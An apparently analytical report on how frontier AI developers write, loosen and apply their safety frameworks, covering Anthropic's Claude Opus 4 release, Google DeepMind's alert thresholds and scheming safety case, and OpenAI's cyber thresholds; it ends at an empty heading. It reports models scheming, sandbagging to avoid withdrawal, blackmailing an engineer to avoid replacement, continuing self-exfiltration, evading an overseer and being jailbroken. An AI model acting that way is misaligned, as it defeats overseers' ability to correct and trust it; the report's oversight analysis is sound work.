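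For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of it. Under the strict measure, a change is silent unless the account makes clear which way the commitment moved. Under the lenient measure, it is silent only if the account does not mention even the general kind of commitment involved. Four of the twelve pairs came from xAI, which published no account, so the rates cover the other eight.

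| Type of commitment | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 392 | 64% | 30% |
| Triggers and thresholds | 60 | 60% | 18% |
| Consequences of a result | 57 | 53% | 28% |

Developers were thus slightly more open about triggers and consequences than about their commitments in general, though the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much. Someone who read only the accounts would still miss the direction of more than half of these changes.

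Some of the revisions were important. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It dropped the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind. By October 2024 it had replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", a change Zhu did not find mentioned in Anthropic's account. Anthropic had therefore begun to move away from pausing well before 2026. Meta, by contrast, stated openly in 2026 that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

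One of the dropped triggers concerned misalignment. In December 2025, xAI's criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. By June 2026, xAI had replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk. The old limit was very lax, but an outsider could have checked whether a model met it.

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and counting those as changes lowers the share to just under half. On the strict measure, 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers seem to mention the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they less often make clear what happened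 to it.

Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude models and made the final decisions alone. No other person coded them independently. Two further Claude models recoded a sample of fifty changes. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction, but less well on whether the developer had announced them. The finding that revisions mostly loosen existing commitments is therefore better supported than the exact rates of unannounced changes. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, where 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced on the strict measure.

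### Retroactive if-then commitments

If developers can loosen a commitment as a model comes close to triggering it, one response is to hold them to the commitments that a careful person would have written years ago. Advocates of these "retroactive if-then commitments" imagine a list drafted in 2020, which would have included a promise to pause if AI models deceived people, behaved in misaligned ways or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things, or come close. The advocates argue that nobody knows which protections would be adequate, so developers should pause until safety researchers agree on some and the developers have put them in place. They would include borderline cases, because they think a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop.

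The agents that got around network restrictions at OpenAI in 2026 would have alarmed most people in 2020, but no general halt followed. Developers have also relaxed triggers they had written down. In 2023 Anthropic treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards. In 2024 it made that threshold a checkpoint for further testing, because it now believed that the capability, at the level it had first specified, did not require those safeguards.

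That decision may have been correct. People writing in 2020 might have expected deception to appear only in far more capable systems, in which case its appearance in weaker ones is less alarming than they would have thought. A list written with hindsight can also include only the signs that have since appeared. And developers who had committed in advance to a response sometimes carried it out when the sign appeared. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because of weapons risks, and it did not halt because the safeguards were ready.

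The proposal's weakest point is the consequence it attaches to the trigger. A low trigger is acceptable in US chemical law because it leads only to a duty to test. Retroactive commitments have an equally low trigger, but it leads to a halt to all development. The only judges are researchers in general, who may never agree, so the pause has no defined end. The same signs would much better justify a narrower rule, under which a developer whose model deceives its testers must explain that behaviour and show that the model is acceptable before releasing it.

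## Claude Opus 4: a capability not ruled out and a tester's advice against release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after two warning signs appeared. After biology tests, the company could not rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold, and an outside tester advised against using an early version because it was so deceptive. Anthropic's policy set out what to do about the biology results but had no rule for deception, so the company relied on its own judgement there.

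### The biology tests

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could have achieved with 2023 tools. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), most of its tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below the threshold. "Rule-in" tests, which show that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to run because they usually need human participants.

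In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25% and the group with Opus 4 63%, which was 2.53 times as high. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant added risk. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

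The result was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The data support that caution, because each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. Taking both to their extremes gives an improvement of between 1.3 and 6.3 times, which could be well within the acceptable range or past the dangerous level.

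The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's line |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.83 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | Same |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Designing virus DNA that evades the screening used by DNA suppliers | No complete success | One complete success |

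Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

One virology score was above Anthropic's line for ruling the capability in, but the company treated it only as a reason for more concern. Anthropic also looked beyond the virology scores when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, too high to rule the threshold out on those tests alone. Anthropic cleared it because it improved people's weapons plans by a factor of only 1.70 and because Deloitte found it about as capable as the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

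The team that ran the tests reported to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision. A separate internal team criticised the report. The report used the highest score any version of the model reached during training, so a weak result from one version was less likely to hide a capability.

### What the policy required

Opus 4 therefore fell under the rule for doubtful cases in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). In a footnote to that rule, Anthropic had anticipated a long period in which models would not be "demonstrably close" to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards without deciding whether the model needed them.

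Anthropic was free to prepare the new safeguards early, but once it had failed to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, its policy barred it from releasing the model under the old ones. Anthropic understated this constraint in its announcement when it called the decision proactive and said that the policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure the model needed.

Early preparation is also why the rule caused so little delay. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not test results required them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start learning from mistakes. It also kept the option of returning to the old safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

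### The ASL-3 protections

The main protection was a set of classifiers, language models that scan each prompt and answer in real time and block dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Slower, more accurate monitors checked conversations afterwards. Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that worked across many weapons questions, and planned to patch them within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions from the classifiers.

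Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. It reasoned that the weapons threats at this threshold did not require protection against such people. The argument may be sound, but a standard is a weak test if the developer can relax it just before having to meet it.

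Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest that provided part of the evidence that the classifiers worked. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on a first question about chemical weapons, only four obtained answers to all eight questions, after an average of about 50 hours of work each. But the contest used earlier classifiers. The ones protecting Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to beat. In automated tests before release, the new system blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreaks with harmful biology questions.

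The policy required Anthropic to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic adopted a "largely qualitative" reading of the overall standard, under which it had to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible, including one requiring it to guard against every route. It also expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. Anthropic itself decided whether this satisfied the policy, a judgment that depends on how one reads "consistently".

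### What Apollo found

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to look for problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo looked for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people overseeing it to reach a goal. It tested an early version of Opus 4 in invented settings, with company names such as "SocialMedia Co." In most scenarios, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". None of the scenarios used the ordinary instruction to be a helpful and honest assistant.

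Apollo reported that this version used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. It took more initiative in its scheming than earlier models and sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. The model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, and it forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself.

Apollo did not think that the model could cause a catastrophe this way. Probably none of these attempts would have worked in practice, and the model was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, either to customers or inside the company, because of how often it schemed in situations where deception was useful. Internal use matters because a model is likely to have the most power to do damage inside its developer or a major government, as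 Anthropic (2025) later noted in a pilot report on sabotage risk.

Apollo also found that the early version could deliberately do badly on a test if it discovered that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. A model that did this in a weapons test would look safer than it was, so Anthropic checked a sample of transcripts from its weapons, cyberattack and AI research tests for deliberate underperformance. It found no sign of a strategy to hide abilities. In one biology test, however, the model planned to hold back detail in about 2% of the transcripts because the request was harmful, even though Anthropic had trained that version not to refuse.

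### The cause and the fix

Anthropic's own testers had seen much the same behaviour in the early version. They traced most of it to the model following harmful system prompts too readily. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a business building on the model gives it at the start of a conversation. When given harmful ones, early versions searched a simulated black market for weapons-grade nuclear material and gave advice on attacking infrastructure.

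While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset. It also made several other changes to the training, because it did not believe the omission was the only cause.

This is a credible explanation of Apollo's results, since Apollo's scenarios relied heavily on unusual system prompts. The fix also reduced the behaviour it targeted. When Anthropic asked early versions to power deceptive products, such as a medical advice app that sold sham treatments, they complied almost every time, whereas the final version complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. But that test measures obedience, which Anthropic said explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely", so the improvement is not direct evidence that the fix addressed the other causes.

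### What Anthropic did and did not retest

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied mainly on an automated auditor, an AI agent that invents scenarios and talks to the model to draw out bad behaviour. Staff spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several versions, and Anthropic collected 414 transcripts from the final one. Based on this and other evidence, Anthropic believed the final model would behave roughly like its other released models in scenarios such as Apollo's.

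Some tests of the final version were less reassuring. In one, the model worked for a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement was more capable and shared its values. Earlier models did this less often. The scenario allowed only blackmail or accepting replacement, and Anthropic found that the model preferred ethical means, such as pleading with managers, when it had them. The final version would also usually continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed an earlier copy of itself had begun one, a behavior Anthropic had trained against only very late.

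Anthropic concluded that these behaviours did not amount to a major new risk. They were hard to provoke, the model nearly always acted openly, and testers found no sign of a hidden goal that persisted across situations. These arguments rest mainly on trustworthiness and partly on inability, because the model was also bad at concealing harmful actions when testers told it to.

Repeating Apollo's tests would have been unusually informative because Apollo had not given Anthropic their full details, so Anthropic could hardly have trained the model to pass them. Anthropic's own auditing tool was slightly less independent. Anthropic later disclosed that it had used the tool to create a few dozen training prompts. It argued that these were too few to affect the audit and saw no appreciable change in the model's behaviour even on the narrow topics they covered. That is probably right, but there was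 no such doubt about Apollo's tests. Anthropic would have had to ask Apollo to run them again, which would have taken time.

### Written rule and company judgement

Anthropic had a policy for unresolved doubt about biological risk, and under it the company released the model with extra safeguards, without having to prove that the model was harmless. It responded to the misalignment finding mostly by trying to fix the model, but it also partly disputed the finding by pointing out how artificial Apollo's scenarios were.

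The policy did not make Apollo's advice a trigger. In it, Anthropic mentioned a model that subverts its operators' goals only as an example of a future risk. The policy required an argument addressing the risk of misaligned goals only for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, and every Anthropic researcher the company surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not. The policy directed Anthropic to consider outside evaluators' findings, but only when it assessed capabilities.

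Apollo's advice concerned an early version of Opus 4, and Anthropic changed the model before release, so it did not release the model against that advice. But if the biology rule had applied to misalignment, changing the model would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to show that the final version no longer schemed at an unusual rate, or treat it as if it still did. A belief based on similar scenarios might not have met that standard. If it did not, Anthropic would have had to arrange a retest or add safeguards designed for a model that might work against it.

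### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check parts of the biology decision. Anthropic published most, but not all, of the main scores and the thresholds it compared them with. Government institutes in the US and the UK ran their own tests before release and were due to receive a nearly complete copy of the capability report. After release, anyone with an account could try to get past the classifiers. But Anthropic did not publish details of the threats it designed the safeguards to stop, so outsiders could not judge whether it had chosen the right threats. The policy also provided for a yearly outside review, which would examine whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were correct.

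Misalignment was harder to check. The government institutes concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and the model's ability to work autonomously. The public knew of Apollo's advice because Anthropic had printed Apollo's summary in the system card. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was among the reports that covered it. Fortune (2025) noted that critics had recently faulted Google and OpenAI for late or missing system cards. A company that published nothing could have received the same advice without the public knowing.

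An outside group, METR, reviewed the misalignment judgement months after the release. In the pilot report, finished in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage to be "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic gave METR the passages removed from the public version and a private report from Apollo, and it published METR's review. Anthropic's policy did not require any of this.

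Another result in the pilot report weakens the case for relying on behavioural tests. Anthropic told the model to give at least one harmful answer, but never in a conversation that an overseer would check. The overseer checked only messages that looked like tests. In the longest version of this game, Opus 4 succeeded 75.3% of the time without writing out any reasoning, compared with 6.3% for Sonnet 3.7. The test messages were easy to recognise, but Anthropic still called the improvement concerning.

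### Later Claude models

Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 safeguards and, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, has been improving them since May 2025. It has had the same doubt about the biology capabilities of later models.

Anthropic has reported on misalignment more regularly since Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, released that August, includes another automated audit of the model's behaviour. The pilot report's conclusions extend to Opus 4.1 but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic saw those two models' awareness of being tested as a warning that future models might be able to subvert its alignment tests. It has since published the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in its 2026 policy, committed to regular Risk Reports.

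## Google's alert thresholds

Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind tries to get an earlier warning. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold some way below each capability threshold, so that the company has time to investigate and prepare before a model becomes dangerous.

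### What an alert requires

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five capability thresholds, which Google calls "critical capability levels". Two concern automating AI research, and the others concern cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

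To work out what that means in practice, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), one or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, and Google estimated how much of each phase AI could automate. Google's tests then measure roughly how much cheaper a model would make such an attack.

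An alert threshold can draw on test scores, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold, consults internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans involve more safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold, it may raise the alert threshold. This makes sense if the alert threshold was set too low, but Google itself decides whether it was.

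A model is still presumed releasable after an alert. Google deems a model acceptable to deploy if its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the framework's capability levels. An alert requires Google to investigate, which is at most a burden of production. The burden is heavier if the model reaches a capability level. Google must then write a safety case, and an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external release. The framework identifies this body only as "the appropriate governance function".

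Whether Google considers a release acceptable depends partly on other companies. If a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer argued this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

### The cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Google responded by adding safeguards and testing more often, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The next two models Google reported on also reached the threshold. The main test is the "key skills" benchmark, a set of hacking challenges. Its hard challenges are at the level of an experienced security professional.

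| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard hacking challenges | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Newer hacking challenges | – | 0 of 13 |
| Cyber alert | Reached | Reached |
| Weapons alert | Reached | Not reached, under a revised framework |
| Situational awareness challenges | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Stealth challenges | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved almost all of the original hard challenges but could not complete any of the newer ones from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold, and released it with safeguards it judged would substantially reduce the risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro was even better at hacking, but Google reached the same conclusion about it, according to the model card quoted by ConductAtlas.

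Every new flagship model now triggers Google's alert, so the alert no longer helps to tell them apart. It did prompt Google to add safeguards and test more often, as an early warning should. Since then, each release has depended on Google's judgement that the model is still below the capability threshold, and outsiders can't check that judgement as easily as a score.

Google also hires independent groups to test its models with their own methods, and says their findings on Gemini 3 Pro informed its decision. Google did not name the groups. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that named testers could at least have confirmed Google's basic facts when the model came out.

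### The weapons alert

Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for weapons. It gave more detailed answers than earlier models and offered real help with some stages of some attacks. Google said it needed further study to determine whether the model had also reached the capability threshold. Google released the model anyway, with extra safeguards supported by an internal safety case.

Google's handling of Deep Think was close to Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Google has a similar rule for when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, so its uncertainty about Deep Think required only safeguards. Google later reported that further analysis had confirmed that the model was below the threshold.

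By then Google had changed the threshold. A model met the old one if it could significantly assist someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause "a mass casualty event". A model meets the new one, introduced in September 2025, if its help would cause additional expected harm at severe scale in a set of reference scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the weapons alert under the revised framework.

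Gemini 3 Pro does not seem to have known less than Deep Think. It scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The alert probably disappeared at least partly because Google was now measuring something else. Google defends the change by arguing that knowledge alone is a poor guide to real harm. There is some evidence for this, since outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved trained people time but gave less trained people minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Google also kept its safeguards in place. Still, a developer that can redefine a threshold after a model has triggered an alert can end the alert without changing the model.

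In April 2026 Google added a lower tier called "tracked capability levels", described in an update to its announcement of version 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The weapons level covers help that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches it needs a risk assessment but not a safety case.

### How long a low score lasts

Google does not test every model it builds, so an alert threshold has to cover models built between tests. In the first version of the framework, Google promised a "safety buffer" for this purpose. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model stayed below the alert threshold, Google assumed that any model built before the next round of tests would stay below the capability threshold.

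The assumption holds only if the gap between the two thresholds is larger than any improvement between tests. Suppose the capability threshold were 11 of the 12 original hacking challenges and the alert threshold were 6. A model that solved 4 would not reach the alert threshold, and a successor that solved 11 would reach both thresholds at once. Google's published results rose by the same amount, seven challenges, between August and November 2025. Google says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the gap too small.

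Google now does a full assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model, so the assumption that a model is releasable matters mostly for updated versions. An update gets another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google can also rely on results from an earlier version of a model within a single release. It ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and did only limited further testing on the final one, because it had found no material change in capability.

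### The external review of the scheming safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes this assumption. Six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published the safety case in 2025.

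The safety case is an argument from inability, based on the premise that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had two abilities. One is situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment. The other is stealth, the ability to get around oversight as well as the most skilled humans could. Phuong and colleagues tested the model on eleven situational awareness challenges and five stealth challenges, and concluded that it was not capable enough to be dangerous.

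The reviewers noted that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card treats a result below the alert threshold as also covering models built before the next regular test. They objected that this is a risky assumption for scheming, because situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth and deception make a product more useful. Google DeepMind will therefore be trying to develop the abilities that the safety case relies on its models lacking. The reviewers asked for the safety case to include an argument setting out "what observed behavior would result in it becoming invalid".

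The later scores give some support to Google's assumption. Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro solved the same number of challenges of each kind, while hacking scores rose sharply. Google left out a fifth stealth challenge for Deep Think because earlier models had already solved it. But with only four stealth challenges, a model could improve a lot without solving another one. Meeting the reviewers' request would be useful even if the assumption has held so far. If Google had said in advance that, for example, solving three stealth challenges would invalidate the safety case, outsiders could tell when Google needed a new safety case.

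The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Ordinary controls had let both changes through. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage's estimated cost exceeded it in the UK alone. These incidents show that one bad change can be enough, so a model might not need to stay hidden for long. Because both were accidents, though, they don't show that a model could do such damage deliberately and repeatedly.

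The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research. If it was only research, invalidating it would not have affected the model's release.

### Misalignment in the framework

Google's rules for misalignment have changed more than its rules for weapons or hacking. In early 2025, Google had two critical levels for "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out how to pursue a goal, including by undermining human control. Google would monitor a model automatically once it reached the first level, but such monitoring would no longer be adequate at the second. By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, Google treated misalignment as exploratory. It still ran the stealth and situational awareness tests, but said it did not tie the results to "explicit risk acceptance criteria", so a bad result would have had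 no defined effect on the release.

Version 3.1 replaced this with a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then periodically assess the risk, including from high-stakes uses inside the company. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

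This is a real trigger for misalignment, and it puts the burden of uncertainty on Google. But it depends on what a model can do, not on whether it has misbehaved. The early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed often but not very competently, and a model like that might never reach Google's level. Google considers how inclined a model is to misbehave mainly after it reaches that level.

At that stage Google can clear the model either by showing that safeguards have made the risk acceptable or by judging that the model is "very unlikely" to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. That judgment is weak if it rests on behavioural tests, because a model with enough situational awareness to reach this level may well recognise that it is being tested.

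### The restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, but gave access only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. According to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, a story from the news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News, the aim was to avoid misuse by hackers, and Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

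AFP's account mentions no threshold in the framework. The cyber alert alone is unlikely to explain the decision, because Google released earlier models more widely after they triggered it. The framework does allow limited releases. Google can treat a small, private deployment as less risky, and it can postpone the full capability assessment when giving a few trusted testers low-risk access. Based on the reported reasons, though, the restriction looks more like Google's choice than a requirement of a written rule.

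Google said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access and would collect feedback from testers before releasing Argon widely. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers would get access next, but Google had not confirmed a date for general release. AFP's account does not mention any test that Argon had to pass first.

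The wait lasted 13 days, until Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October. Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's capabilities, outside testing and how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. Its weapons section considers whether Argon recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them, and a separate assessment looks for cheating and overreach. The report also describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind.

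For those 13 days, Google held back general access to Argon while testers tried the model, which was more cautious than an alert required. If the delay was voluntary, Google could release its next model to everyone on the first day without breaking its framework.

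## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds: GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

Google can keep developing a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds, but OpenAI has promised to stop development at the highest level of its framework until it has worked out adequate protections. Two cases in 2026 tested OpenAI's rules on hacking ability. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required for a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In August OpenAI held back a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, before it was sure the model had reached the highest level.

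### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level opens a route with no precedent. For cybersecurity, the levels work like this:

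| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove existing limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal |
| During development | Strong security controls | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |
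| Before large-scale use inside OpenAI | Safeguards against misalignment (the disputed requirement) | Safeguards already in place from development |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |

To clear a model at either level, OpenAI must find that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard the framework does not quantify. The framework also has no general rule for a model whose level is in doubt, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to assume the higher level. However, OpenAI's advisers can ask for more research, and the framework calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

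Those advisers are the OpenAI leaders who form the Safety Advisory Group. They review the test results, assess the safeguards and make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he or she designates, then decides whether to release the model and can accept whatever risk remains. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them, because the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. Outside experts may supply evidence but have no vote.

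Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The framework repeatedly uses the word "require", but its requirements are only as firm as the chief executive's view of what risk is acceptable.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the cyber threshold

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. On the most realistic test, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

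OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because none of them included a well-defended target. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model could not solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI still applied the High safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Paid testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the main filter in those safeguards, working with earlier models, and found six universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built another in about ten hours. It worked on 77.8% of the test requests with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI decided that these findings should not block the release. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it would still detect users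 who found one, and that it could patch them quickly.

### The disputed requirement

According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had rated the model High without implementing safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken both its own framework and a new California law that makes such frameworks binding.

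The dispute is about two columns of one table in the framework. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a High cyber model, with no further condition. In the risk column, OpenAI explains that a model able to get around the company's technical controls could undermine all its other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction.

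The Midas Project read the safeguard as a requirement for every High cyber model. OpenAI read the phrase about autonomy as limiting the requirement to models with long-range autonomy. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous", explained what it had meant, and promised to clarify this in future versions. It also told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

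The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy that requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any High model with this ability. The cyber requirement would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models. OpenAI's reading is closer to the requirement's purpose, since a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to sabotage a company from within. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, was not convinced that the rule was ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release even if it was.

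The two readings assign the burden of proof differently. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still have cleared the model by showing that it lacked autonomy, which an appendix to the framework lists as one acceptable argument. But OpenAI would have had to prove this, and it admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's own reading, it owed no safeguards unless the model was capable of such autonomy. Its proxy tests and expert opinions would probably have met a burden of production, but probably not a burden of persuasion.

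OpenAI also resolved two similar doubts in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had a High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model fell short on autonomy even though it could not reliably measure it. The system card reports that a US government testing centre saw the model still making progress on hard security tasks after tens of hours. This does not meet the framework's definition, which involves completing an attack without direction, but it is a reason to doubt OpenAI's assumption about autonomy.

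The evidence on misalignment was also inconclusive. Apollo Research, which had advised against using an early version of Claude Opus 4, found low but non-zero rates of deception in GPT-5.3-Codex. The model sometimes did badly on purpose on knowledge tests, and in some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's monitoring of the model's internal use suggested that misbehaviour was rare. But the monitors reviewed the model's work only afterwards, and OpenAI conceded that this would not have been adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment.

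### What California's law adds

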